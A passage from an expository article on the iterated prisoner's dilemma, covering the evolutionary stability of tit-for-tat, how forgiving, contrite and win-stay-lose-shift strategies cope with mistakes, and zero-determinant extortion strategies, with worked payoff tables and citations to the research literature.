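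García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, because ALLD cannot enter a TFT population by itself but can enter once ALLC has spread. They credit Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein (1984) with the result that no strategy in this game is evolutionarily stable in Maynard Smith's sense. TFT therefore shares its weakness with every other strategy. When everyone uses the same strategy, some situations never arise, and a newcomer that behaves differently only in those situations will always tie. Suspicious tit-for-tat, for example, ties with ALLD because it defects in every round against ALLD and against its own copies.

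### When forgiveness earns more

TFT can lose ground by chance through drift, but Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that it can also lose ground because another strategy outscores it. They concluded that no pure (deterministic) strategy can be evolutionarily stable in this game if δ is high enough, which they thought cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions.

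*The Evolution of Norms* (Bendor and Swistak, 2001) gives an example in which almost everyone plays TFT, a few play tit-for-two-tats, and a few play suspicious tit-for-tat. TFT and tit-for-two-tats cooperate fully with each other, so their scores can differ only in matches against suspicious tit-for-tat. TFT retaliates against suspicious tit-for-tat's opening defection, and the two programs then take turns defecting for the rest of the match. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the opening defection, and both programs cooperate from the second round. At δ = 0.9, TFT earns 23.7 points from its match and tit-for-two-tats earns 27.

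If the population is 90% TFT and 5% of each newcomer, TFT averages 29.68 points, tit-for-two-tats 29.85 and suspicious tit-for-tat 25.8. TFT's retaliation keeps suspicious tit-for-tat in last place, but the TFT players lose points by retaliating, while the tit-for-two-tats players share the benefit. Tit-for-two-tats scores higher than TFT whenever δ is above 2/3. This is the credibility problem again, because at those values a player scores more by overlooking a lone defection than by answering it.

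A gap of 0.17 points can eliminate TFT or barely affect it, depending on how players change strategy. If everyone copies the highest scorer, the whole population plays tit-for-two-tats in the next generation. A program that defects in odd rounds and cooperates in even ones can then exploit the population, earning 40.5 points per match without ever provoking retaliation. If strategies instead grow in proportion to their scores, suspicious tit-for-tat dies out quickly and TFT loses very little, unless new suspicious players keep arriving.

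The argument extends to every pure strategy because each must respond to an unexpected defection in one fixed way. Whether the established strategy retaliates or forgives, some possible newcomer rewards players who do the opposite. A third strategy that differs from the established one only in that response then earns more. Bendor and Swistak proved a version of this result for almost any repeated two-player game in which the future matters enough. They showed that no pure strategy that depends only on its own history with its current partner is stable under every process in which better-scoring strategies grow faster.

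They also solved this problem by taking account of how a partner treats others. Simply punishing those who fail to punish a defector leads to a regress, because someone must then punish those who fail to punish the non-punishers. Their "conformity" strategy avoids this by keeping one label for each player. Everyone starts as a friend, and anyone who defects against a friend or cooperates with a foe becomes a foe permanently. This strategy is stable under every such process if δ is high enough, and it is hardly more complex than TFT. But it needs reliable information about matches between other players, which the programs in Axelrod's tournaments didn't have, and a single false report would permanently turn a friend into a foe.

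### Robustness in a weaker sense

Using a different definition of stability doesn't restore TFT's special status. *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* (Kuhn, 2019) explains how the definitions relate. No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma meets the strictest definitions, while the loosest admit strategies with every level of cooperation, from none to full, including both ALLD and TFT.

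In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, Bendor and Swistak (1997) proved that, under a standard evolutionary process, strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share of the population to avoid being displaced. Less efficient strategies, whose users earn less together, need a larger share, and pure defection needs the largest.

At δ = 0.9, TFT holds up against ALLD if it makes up more than 6% of the population. It needs more than 54% against a cleverer invader that defects in the first round as a password, then cooperates with players that did the same and always defects against the rest. This strategy earns 28 points against its own copies and 14 against TFT, which gets 9.

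This is a good defence of Axelrod's main intuition, though Bendor and Swistak say that part of his evolutionary story is false. The argument supports a class of strategies and gives no reason to prefer TFT within it. It also depends on the evolutionary process, since copying the highest scorer can still eliminate TFT in one generation. Within those limits, it explains why cooperation might be common even though no cooperative strategy is permanently safe. Populations should reach reciprocity more easily than universal defection and lose it less easily.

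### Cycles of cooperation and defection

García and van Veelen emphasise that populations eventually lose cooperation. In 2016 they proved that, in a long enough game, indirect invasions can displace every Nash equilibrium. Such invasions can also lead from defection to cooperation. Suspicious tit-for-tat can spread by drift among ALLD players because nobody cooperates first, so it never has anything to reciprocate. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner can then enter. At δ = 0.9, it earns 27 points against suspicious tit-for-tat, with mutual cooperation from the second round, and 8.1 against ALLD. A single such player, without a cluster, outscores the defectors once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up about 10% of the population. A single TFT player would need only about 7%, because TFT loses less to ALLD.

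García and van Veelen simulated populations of finite automata to see whether evolving programs follow these routes. An automaton is a machine whose current state determines its move and whose next state depends on what the opponent does. Mutations could add or delete a state, change a state's move, or redirect a transition, so automata could grow to any size and any one could eventually turn into any other. In one run, 512 automata played with δ = 0.75, payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and a mutation probability of one in ten thousand. Average payoffs swung repeatedly between the levels of mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

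Earlier simulations had often produced more hopeful results, partly because they were short. Axelrod's evolutionary simulations, published in 1987, used populations of twenty for 50 to 150 generations. TFT-like strategies were prevalent, although some cycles already appeared. David Fogel's 1993 simulations showed cooperation emerging from defection, but most ran for 200 generations, too few to show whether cooperation would later collapse. Kristian Lindgren ran his simulations for up to 90,000 generations and saw cycles.

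García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated players would still go through the cycles, because their theorem covers strategies of any complexity. They think the level of cooperation depends more on which new strategies appear and how often. This seems right for open-ended evolution. A designer who controls which variants enter a population has more influence and could, for example, keep out unconditional cooperators.

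It is also unclear how far the impossibility results apply to real players. *Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* suggests that they may be a technicality that depends on players never making mistakes. Strategies can tie indefinitely only if the situations in which they differ never arise, and even rare mistakes would create those situations. Robert Boyd, in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989), showed that when mistakes occur, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. ALLD meets that condition, but TFT does not, because in a game long enough for TFT to deter defection, a TFT player would do better to overlook a lone defection than to retaliate.

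## Why do forgiving and retaliating strategies fare differently once mistakes occur?

Most of the stability results for TFT assume that players always make the move they intend and always observe the other's move correctly. With noise, a player may defect when its rule calls for cooperation, or the reverse (an execution error), or it may misread the other's move (a perception error). Either error can lead two cooperating players into situations they would otherwise never reach, and TFT, grim trigger, GTFT and WSLS respond to those situations very differently.

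### One mistaken defection

Suppose A and B use the same strategy and have been cooperating when B defects by mistake. The table shows what follows if neither makes another mistake. A's move is listed first, and GTFT forgives with probability g = 1/3.

| Both players use | Mistake | One round later | Two rounds later | Three rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | CD | DC | CD | DC |
| Grim trigger | CD | DD | DD | DD |
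| GTFT | CD | CC (chance 1/3) or DC (2/3) | CC, or another 1/3 chance of it | CC, or another 1/3 chance of it |
| WSLS | CD | DD | CC | CC |

If B defects by mistake under tit-for-tat (TFT), A retaliates in the next round while B copies A's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of the 3 they would earn by both cooperating. Under grim trigger, both players defect from then on, including the one who made the mistake, and each earns 1 point per round.

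GTFT players start the same alternation as TFT players, but in each round the injured player has a one-in-three chance of forgiving. One-sided defection therefore lasts three rounds on average, counting the mistake itself. The pair earns 5 points instead of 6 in each of these rounds, so a mistake lowers their combined score by about 3 points.

WSLS recovers in a fixed number of rounds. A has just earned S, so it switches to defection, while B has just earned T, so it repeats its defection. Both then earn P, so both switch back to cooperation. The pair loses 5 points, more than under GTFT, because the recovery includes a round of mutual defection. A bears the whole loss, earning 1 point over the two rounds instead of 6. B earns 5 + 1 = 6, the same as it would have earned by cooperating.

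### Why two TFT players average 2.25

Further mistakes do not return a pair of TFT players to lasting cooperation. Let ε be the small chance that any one move comes out wrong. The players are always either both cooperating, taking turns to defect, or both defecting. When both are cooperating or both are defecting, a mistake by either player starts the alternation, with a probability of about 2ε per round. During the alternation, a mistake by the player due to cooperate leads to mutual defection, and a mistake by the player due to defect restores mutual cooperation, each with probability ε per round.

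In the long run, the pair must enter each of these conditions as often as it leaves it. It therefore spends a quarter of its time cooperating, half alternating and a quarter defecting, which gives

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25 points per round.

Two tit-for-tat players who sometimes make mistakes earn the same long-run average as two players who toss coins. The error rate doesn't affect this average, so halving it only doubles the time the pair takes to reach it. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that even the smallest amount of noise sharply reduces tit-for-tat's performance.

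This result applies to long games. With 1% noise, each TFT player still has a 75% chance of cooperating in round 35 and a 57% chance in round 100. The players average 2.94 points per round in a ten-round match and 2.46 in a 200-round match. In *The Calculus of Selfishness* (2010), Sigmund points out that the order of the two idealisations matters: TFT looks sound if noise vanishes while the length of the game stays fixed, but not if the game becomes endless while some noise remains.

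The figure of 2.25 also depends on players cooperating by mistake as often as they defect by mistake. Sigmund considers players who sometimes fail to cooperate, perhaps because they have run out of money, but never cooperate by accident. Two TFT players then end up in mutual defection and stay there, because no mistake can get them out.

Forgiver falls in between. After one mistake, two Forgiver players take turns defecting, just as TFT players do. But any second mistake restores cooperation, either directly or after one round of mutual defection, because Forgiver cooperates after such a round. The pair therefore spends half its time cooperating and half alternating, for an average payoff of 2.75.

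### How much generosity is safe?

Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) players cooperate with probability g after their partner defects. The larger g is, the faster they recover from a mistake. If g is too large, however, the partner can profit by defecting deliberately, and two kinds of this exploitation limit how large g can be.

A partner might defect once and then cooperate again. The defection gains T − R. With probability 1 − g, GTFT retaliates in the next round and the partner earns S instead of R. In a long game, this doesn't pay if T − R ≤ (1 − g)(R − S), or

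g ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

The partner might instead defect in every round. GTFT then cooperates with probability g, so the partner averages gT + (1 − g)P. That is no better than steady cooperation if

g ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

The largest safe generosity is the smaller of the two limits:

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With the standard payoffs, the limits are 1/3 and 1/2, so g can be at most 1/3. When g is 1/3, a partner who defects in every second round earns 5 points when it defects and an average of 1 when it cooperates. This total of 6 is the same as a partner who always cooperates earns over two rounds. A designer who wants cooperation to be strictly better should choose a slightly smaller g.

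If the game may end after any round, retaliation is less certain and g must be smaller. The first limit becomes 1 − (T − R)/[δ(R − S)], which is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9. It reaches zero at δ = 2/3, where TFT itself only just deters alternation. The payoffs matter even more. With the values of 200, 1, −1 and −200 that Rapoport and colleagues proposed, GTFT can safely forgive only 1% of defections.

### The price of forgiving a defector

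"Safe" here means that GTFT gives its partner no reason to defect, but it can still lose points to a partner who defects anyway. The table shows average points per round in a long game against ALLD.

| Strategy | Earns against ALLD | ALLD earns |
|---|---|---|
| TFT or grim trigger | 1 | 1 |
| GTFT with g = 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| WSLS or Forgiver | 0.5 | 3 |

Against an opponent that always defects, generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) cooperates in a third of the rounds and gains nothing from it. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) cooperates in every second round, because it switches after each round of mutual defection.

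These losses make it much harder for a forgiving strategy to enter a population of defectors. At δ = 0.9, GTFT players with g = 1/3 have to meet one another in about 17% of their matches to outscore the defectors, WSLS players in about 21%, and TFT players in just under 5%. If players meet at random, GTFT has to make up more than half of the population to outscore ALLD, TFT needs just over 1/17, and WSLS never outscores ALLD at these payoffs.

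WSLS fails here for the same reason that B lost nothing by its mistake in the earlier example. A player who deliberately defects against WSLS earns T and then P before cooperation resumes, instead of earning R twice. WSLS deters this only if T + δP < R + δR, or equivalently if δ > (T − R)/(R − P). *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) derives the same condition for the evolutionary stability of WSLS. With the standard payoffs, δ would have to exceed 2/2 = 1, which is impossible. Defecting and cooperating earn the same in an endless game (δ = 1), and defecting earns more in any other. At δ = 0.9, ALLD earns 31.05 points against WSLS, while WSLS earns 30 against itself.

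Pure WSLS is only just unstable at T = 5, so a small change to the payoffs or the strategy can make it stable. If T were 4.5, it would be stable for δ above 0.75. A player could also cooperate with probability slightly below 1 after mutual defection, which makes the punishment last longer. This may be why Boerlijst and colleagues still found mixtures of WSLS-like strategies surviving at T = 5.

### How TFT prepares the ground

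In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population in which strategies responded only to the partner's last move. Each strategy had two randomly chosen probabilities, one of cooperating after the partner cooperated and one of cooperating after the partner defected. Players then imitated those who scored better. As Sigmund describes the results, strategies close to always defecting did best at first, by exploiting the many players who retaliated too weakly or not at all. Once those players had gone, a strategy close to tit-for-tat often spread and displaced the defectors. A strategy close to generous tit-for-tat then replaced it.

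The last step is easiest to follow in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner a larger benefit b. Cooperating once more loses c now and raises the chance that the partner cooperates next time by p − q, so it is worthwhile if (p − q)b > c. Among TFT players p − q is 1, so newcomers who cooperate more do better. As the population becomes more forgiving, p − q shrinks, and the advantage disappears when q reaches 1 − c/b, which is GTFT's safe limit in this game. In a population that is more forgiving than that, or that barely responds to its partners, less cooperative newcomers do better. Sigmund calls TFT a pivot of this process and not its target.

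Generous tit-for-tat could not have displaced the defectors by itself, because it loses too much to them while it is rare. Even with tit-for-tat's help, the sequence occurs only if a strategy close enough to tit-for-tat is present at the start. Sigmund told the science magazine Discover that he did not want to suggest that such generous cooperation was the usual outcome.

Nowak and Sigmund then let strategies depend on the player's own last move as well as the opponent's, and allowed new strategies to appear by mutation. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), they reported that WSLS did unexpectedly well because it corrects mistakes and exploits unconditional cooperators (ALLC). When a WSLS player defects against ALLC by accident, it earns the temptation payoff T and keeps defecting. This prevents ALLC from spreading among WSLS players as it does among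 TFT players, where it opens the way to defectors.

Sigmund's later calculations show how much these results depend on which strategies are available. He considered the donation game in a population of 100, with rare mistakes and new strategies arriving only occasionally. The table gives the most common strategy in the long run and its share:

| Available strategies | b = 2.5c | b = 4c |
|---|---|---|
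| ALLD, TFT | TFT, 97% | TFT, 99% |
| ALLD, TFT, ALLC | ALLD, 64% | ALLD, 66% |
| ALLD, ALLC, WSLS | ALLD, 80% | WSLS, 90% |
| ALLD, ALLC, WSLS, TFT | WSLS, 50% | WSLS, 95% |

Tit-for-tat (TFT) fares badly once unconditional cooperators (ALLC) are added to the population. Adding TFT lets win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) prevail when the benefit of cooperation is 2.5 times its cost (b = 2.5c), where WSLS would otherwise lose to unconditional defectors (ALLD). Imhof, Nowak and Fudenberg (2007) found the same pattern with these four strategies in *Tit-for-Tat or Win-Stay, Lose-Shift?*. Selection favours ALLD if the benefit of cooperation is below a critical value and WSLS if it is above. It never favours TFT, but the presence of TFT lowers the critical value.

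Both values of b in the table favor WSLS more than Axelrod's payoffs do. In the donation game, WSLS is borderline stable at b = 2c, so the 95% in the last row is weak evidence about the standard game.

### Contrition

GTFT and WSLS forgive regardless of who defected first. Contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, takes this into account by giving each player a good or bad standing. Both players start in good standing, and cooperating always puts a player in good standing. A player who defects is in good standing afterwards only if it was in good standing before and the other player was not, because the defection then counts as a justified punishment. The contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not.

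Suppose again that B defects against A by mistake. B is now in bad standing, so A can defect in the next round without damaging its own standing. B accepts the punishment by cooperating in that round, which restores its good standing, and then both cooperate again. Over the rounds of the mistake and the punishment, each player earns 5 points instead of 6, so the pair loses only 2 points, less than with GTFT or WSLS.

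Contrition also makes the threat of retaliation credible, which it is not under TFT in long games. An injured contrite player gains by retaliating, because its partner will cooperate and then not retaliate in turn. A deliberate defector earns 5 + 0 over two rounds instead of 3 + 3. Boerlijst and colleagues show that contrite tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable if players sometimes make mistakes in execution. It enters a population of defectors as easily as TFT does, because ALLD can exploit it only in the first round.

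Their simulations support this. They used infinitely repeated games in which one move in a thousand went wrong, and let strategies depend on both players' standing. With T raised to 5.5, contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives took over in 79 of 100 runs that started from a population of defectors. Remorse and its relatives took over in the other 21. Remorse cooperates only after mutual cooperation or when it is in bad standing, and it is stable where T + δP > R + δR, a condition under which WSLS is not stable. With T at 3.5, contrite strategies took over in 71 runs and WSLS-like ones in 20.

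Sigmund nevertheless warns that unconditional cooperators (ALLC) can do as well as contrite players in a contrite population and spread by drift, as they do among TFT players. Mistakes put ALLC at a slight disadvantage. When a contrite partner defects by accident, a contrite player then earns 5 points by defecting once while the partner cooperates, whereas an ALLC player earns 3. If 1% of moves are mistakes, this difference averages only about 0.02 points per round, which is weak protection against drift in a small population.

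Misperception is the more serious weakness. Suppose B cooperates but A sees a defection. A records B as being in bad standing and punishes it. B treats this as an unprovoked defection and punishes A in the following round. By then A has returned to cooperating and treats B's punishment as a new offence. They alternate from then on and average 2.5 points, just as TFT players would. Contrition doesn't end the cycle because it works only when the offender registers its own offence, and here each player counts its own defections as justified.

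Misperceptions do much less damage to the other two forgiving strategies. If a WSLS player misreads a cooperative move, one round of one-sided defection and one of mutual defection follow before cooperation returns. GTFT ignores a third of misread moves and recovers from the rest by chance. When Boerlijst and colleagues included mistakes in perception, contrite tit-for-tat could no longer sustain cooperation. They then constructed Prudent Pavlov, which changes the rules of standing and is stable against both kinds of mistake.

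### Longer memory and moving in turn

A player can't reproduce contrition by remembering only a fixed number of rounds. If both players defected in every remembered round, the player can't tell whose defections were justified. Standing avoids this problem by summarizing the whole history in one label for each player.

A longer record of moves can also be used to lengthen the punishment. WSLS cooperates if the two players' moves matched in the last round. A player with two rounds of memory can require matching moves in both of the last two, and the all-or-none family of strategies extends this rule to any number of rounds. After a mistake, two such players defect together for two rounds and then cooperate. A deliberate defector gains 2 points and then loses 2 in each of two later rounds, so with the standard payoffs the strategy deters defection once δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 0.62. The longer punishment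 removes the borderline problem of WSLS and reduces ALLD's average payoff from 3 points per round to 2.33, the same as against GTFT. However, the pair loses 9 points after each accident, compared with 5 for WSLS players.

Some strategies try to distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones. Tit-for-two-tats does this crudely, by treating every isolated defection as an accident. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a more elaborate strategy, DBS, which led Harper and colleagues' noisy tournament. DBS builds a model of its opponent's regular behaviour and uses it to classify an unexpected move as noise or a real change. This works best against opponents whose rules are mostly deterministic.

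Theory is less developed for strategies with longer memory than for memory-one strategies, and Pal and colleagues describe the literature on them as comparatively scarce. The number of possible strategies grows so fast with memory length that researchers have to choose which ones to include, and Sigmund's four-strategy table shows how adding one strategy can change the winner. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes principles for choosing them. The first is that the set should be unbiased and its members computationally equivalent.

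The timing of moves can matter as much as memory. In many exchanges the players take turns, so each sees the other's latest move before choosing. One mistaken defection between TFT players then leads to unbroken mutual defection, because each move copies the one before. WSLS also fails because it cooperates only if the last two moves matched, so after one mistake the moves repeat D, D, C without end. Forgiver only half solves the problem when moves are simultaneous, but it works well when players take turns. The injured player defects once, the offender cooperates, and both carry on cooperating. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* compares 26 simple rules for the alternating game, and Forgiver does best.

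According to *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, the same memory-one strategies can enforce cooperation in the simultaneous and alternating games as long as nobody errs. Once errors occur, every cooperative strategy that is a Nash equilibrium of the alternating game must randomise, cooperating after mutual defection with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate. None of these strategies is evolutionarily stable. Simulated populations often cooperate less when moves alternate than when they are simultaneous, although the difference is smaller than this result suggests.

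### Which mistakes and which partners reward forgiveness?

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used tournaments, an ecological simulation and theoretical analysis to compare generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS). The only noise they studied was in execution, where a player makes a move it did not intend. They found that a generous version of tit-for-tat was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, and that a contrite version did even better when the others had adapted. They judged WSLS not to be robust.

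The long-run averages for pairs of strategies help explain these findings. The table gives the row strategy's points per round in an endless game with the standard payoffs and rare, symmetric mistakes in execution. GTFT again has g = 1/3.

| | TFT | GTFT | Contrite | WSLS | ALLC | ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2.25 | 3 | 2.56 | 2.25 | 3 | 1 |
| GTFT | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Contrite | 2.56 | 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 3 | 1 |
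| WSLS | 2.25 | 3 | 2.33 | 3 | 4 | 0.5 |

A contrite player can repair its own mistakes but not those of a TFT partner, because TFT retaliates when punished. It therefore averages 2.56 against TFT, while GTFT averages 3. The contrite player also earns 3 against generous or contrite partners, and defectors can't exploit it. WSLS does well against copies of itself and players it can exploit, but badly against TFT, contrite players and ALLD.

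This does not contradict Nowak and Sigmund's view that WSLS is more robust than TFT, because the two sets of researchers studied different opponents. Once WSLS is common in an evolving population, it mostly meets its own copies, and its exploitation of ALLC protects it. In a tournament, it has to play whatever strategies are entered.

Forgiveness helps most against partners who reciprocate but do not forgive. In a long game against TFT, switching from TFT to GTFT raises a player's average payoff by 0.75 points. Against ALLD, the same switch lowers it by 0.33. If every partner plays either TFT or ALLD, GTFT does better than TFT as long as fewer than 69% play ALLD. But if the reciprocating partners use GTFT, a TFT player also averages 3 points against them, because their forgiveness restores cooperation after a mistake. Even a few defectors then make TFT the better choice, because GTFT players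 lose points to defectors while TFT players benefit equally from others' forgiveness.

If players know when they have made a mistake, contrition repairs cooperation and loses fewer points than forgiveness. If moves can be misread, a player has to forgive without knowing who was at fault, as generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift do. Short games favour retaliation whether moves are mistaken or misread. In a ten-round match with 1% noise, two tit-for-tat players lose only about half a point each to mistakes, while generous tit-for-tat loses 3 more points than tit-for-tat against a player who always defects. Tit-for-tat is then the better choice if more than about one partner in seven always defects.

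## Can an opponent exploit a reciprocating agent?

Retaliation can deter an opponent from defecting outright, but a subtler opponent could cooperate less often than the other player while still cooperating just enough to make that player's cooperation worthwhile. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that simple strategies with only one round of memory can guarantee a player an unfair share in this way. Game theorists had generally assumed that no such strategies existed.

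### Tying the two scores together

Press and Dyson proved that a memory-one player can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. They named these rules zero-determinant strategies, after a quantity in their proof (the determinant of a matrix) that the rules set to zero. The relation that matters for exploitation is

own payoff − P = χ × (other's payoff − P).

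A player's surplus is the amount it earns above P, the payoff for mutual defection. An extortioner keeps its surplus at χ (chi) times its opponent's, where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, for example, the extortioner's surplus is always three times its opponent's.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a proof that needs no determinants. It begins by counting the player's own changes of move. Nobody can switch from cooperation to defection twice without switching back in between, so over a long game the two kinds of switch are equally common. Let v be the share of rounds that end in each outcome, and p the player's probability of cooperating after it. Then

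(1 − p(CC)) v(CC) + (1 − p(CD)) v(CD) = p(DC) v(DC) + p(DD) v(DD).

This holds against any opponent, because the opponent's behaviour affects only the shares v. The player chooses its four probabilities so that each outcome shifts its next move, towards cooperation or defection, in proportion to the player's surplus minus χ times the opponent's. By the equation above, these shifts average zero over a long game, so the player's surplus minus χ times the opponent's must also average zero, which gives the extortion relation.

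With the standard payoffs and χ = 3, the calculation looks like this:

| Last round | Own surplus | Other's surplus | Own − 3 × other's | Divided by 26 | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any divisor from 13 upwards, not just 26, keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1 and enforces the same relation.

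The extortioner in the last column does not look especially aggressive. It usually cooperates after mutual cooperation, and it forgives half the defections against it, which is more than TFT does. But it sometimes defects against a cooperator, and it always defects after mutual defection.

### An opponent who adapts

Suppose the opponent cooperates in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4, so it averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11 = 3.73 points per round. The opponent averages (7 × 3)/11 = 1.91. Their surpluses are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

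The opponent's surplus is always a third of the extortioner's, so it can raise its own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. Both scores peak when the opponent cooperates fully, so an opponent who adjusts its behaviour towards whatever earns more will tend to end up cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated this with χ = 5 and an opponent who improved its strategy in small steps. In all ten runs they display, the extortioner reached its maximum of 3.94 while the opponent got 1.59. They did not prove that every path of small improvements leads to this outcome. Some researchers have since built learning agents designed to shape how their opponents learn.

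As χ grows, though, the opponent's incentive to cooperate shrinks towards zero. The extortioner's best possible score rises towards 4.33, but the opponent's falls towards 1, which the opponent could get by always defecting.

A longer memory doesn't help the opponent escape extortion either. Press and Dyson showed that, against a given memory-one player, any strategy with a longer memory produces the same scores as some memory-one strategy. Knowing that the extortioner might change its strategy could help. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of a sum and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Refusing makes sense only if the proposer might come back with a better offer, so it is useless against an extortioner that has "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, and won't change its strategy.

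### What reciprocators earn against an extortioner

TFT belongs to the same family of strategies. When χ = 1, the quantity held at zero is the player's surplus minus the opponent's, which is 0, −5, 5 and 0 after the four outcomes. Dividing these values by 5 and adding 1 to the first two gives TFT's cooperation probabilities of 1, 0, 1 and 0. TFT therefore enforces equal scores in a long game, which is a stronger version of the earlier result that it never loses a match by more than 5 points.

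When an extortioner meets TFT, their surpluses must be equal, but the extortioner's must also be three times TFT's, so both must be zero. The extortioner defects, TFT retaliates, and eventually both defect in the same round, after which neither cooperates again. If the extortioner opens with a defection, this takes about three rounds on average.

Other strategies fare differently. The table gives average points per round in a long game without mistakes against the χ = 3 extortioner worked out above:

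| Opponent | Opponent earns | Extortioner earns |
|---|---|---|
| TFT, grim trigger or ALLD | 1 | 1 |
| WSLS | 1.45 | 2.36 |
| GTFT with g = 1/3 | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| ALLC | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Against the extortioner, following Axelrod's advice to retaliate lowers a player's score. TFT avoids being outscored, but it earns no more than a player who always defects, while the strategy that never retaliates earns the most. GTFT lets the extortioner outscore it by more than a point per round, but keeps the extortioner below the 3 points that steady cooperation would have brought.

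### Extortion in a population

An extortioner's success against other strategies doesn't help it spread, because as it spreads, it meets more extortioners. Two extortioners end up with P, the payoff for mutual defection, because neither ever cooperates after both have defected. An unconditional cooperator entering a population of χ = 3 extortioners earns 1.91 per round, while the extortioners earn 1 from one another.

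Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, make the same point with a different zero-determinant strategy. It lets a player set any opponent's average score to any value between P and R, but not the player's own. In their example, the strategy holds every opponent to 2 points and beats WSLS by 2.455 to 2. But WSLS players earn 3 from each other, while the score-fixers earn only 2, so WSLS drove them to extinction whatever the starting mix. When Adami and Hintze let strategies mutate, a population that began with the score-fixing strategy evolved away from it.

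Adami and Hintze make an exception for players that can recognise their own kind. Such players could cooperate with each other and use a zero-determinant strategy on everyone else, much as Southampton's team programs did in the 2004 tournament. If they use the score-fixing strategy, they outcompete ALLD once they exceed 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve to counteract the recognition, for instance by imitating the signal.

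Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund reached similar conclusions by simulating the donation game. With their settings, extortion did well only in populations of about ten players or fewer. In larger populations, it mattered mainly as a step from defection to cooperation. Extortioners tie with unconditional defectors, so they can spread among them by chance, and more cooperative strategies can then displace the extortioners. WSLS earns more than an extortioner in direct competition whenever the population exceeds 1 + χ players, so five players are enough when χ = 3.

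Extortion can succeed between two separate populations, because extortioners in the same population never play each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund modelled hosts and the symbionts living inside them, and let the symbionts evolve faster. The symbionts gained at first by adjusting quickly to their hosts. In the long run the hosts evolved to extort them, and in one simulation the hosts took more than 90% of the surplus. When both sides evolved at the same pace, neither could extort the other. An extortioner that adapts too quickly loses its advantage, because once it has made its opponents cooperate, it is tempted to defect all the time.

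### Generous versions

Reversing the reference point of the extortion relation gives a very different kind of strategy:

R − own payoff = χ × (R − other's payoff).

If the players fall short of mutual cooperation, the player using this rule now loses more than the opponent. With χ = 3, for example, the player averages 0.69 points per round against ALLD, which averages 2.23. These scores are 2.31 and 0.77 below the 3 points each would get from mutual cooperation. The opponent still does best by cooperating, but full cooperation now gives both players 3 points.

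In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that evolution among zero-determinant strategies leads from extortion to these generous ones. They call a strategy robust if no newcomer is more likely to replace it than one whose strategy makes no difference to its score. When payoffs affect reproduction only weakly, a generous zero-determinant strategy in a population of N is robust if its χ is above 1 and no greater than (2N − 1)/(N + 1). The upper limit is 1.97 for 100 players and approaches 2 as the population grows, so a generous player can lose up to about twice as much as an uncooperative opponent and still be robust. TFT has a χ of exactly 1, so it just misses being robust.

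Stewart and Plotkin then let populations explore all memory-one strategies in the donation game with b = 3c. Except in very small populations, selection favoured generous strategies, and populations spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous zero-determinant ones than expected by chance. Because these strategies fill a tiny part of the strategy space, populations could still have spent much of their time elsewhere. Strategies near WSLS also did well, and in Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations they dominated large populations. Stewart and Plotkin acknowledge that the winner depends on the population size, the mutation rate and the strategies available. With Axelrod's payoffs WSLS is only borderline stable, which probably improves the case for generosity there.

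### People against extortionate programs

These models assume that players copy or drift towards whatever earns more, which people may not do. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 first-year students at two German universities each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The payoffs T, R, P and S were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing. The students knew neither how long the game would last nor that they were playing a program.

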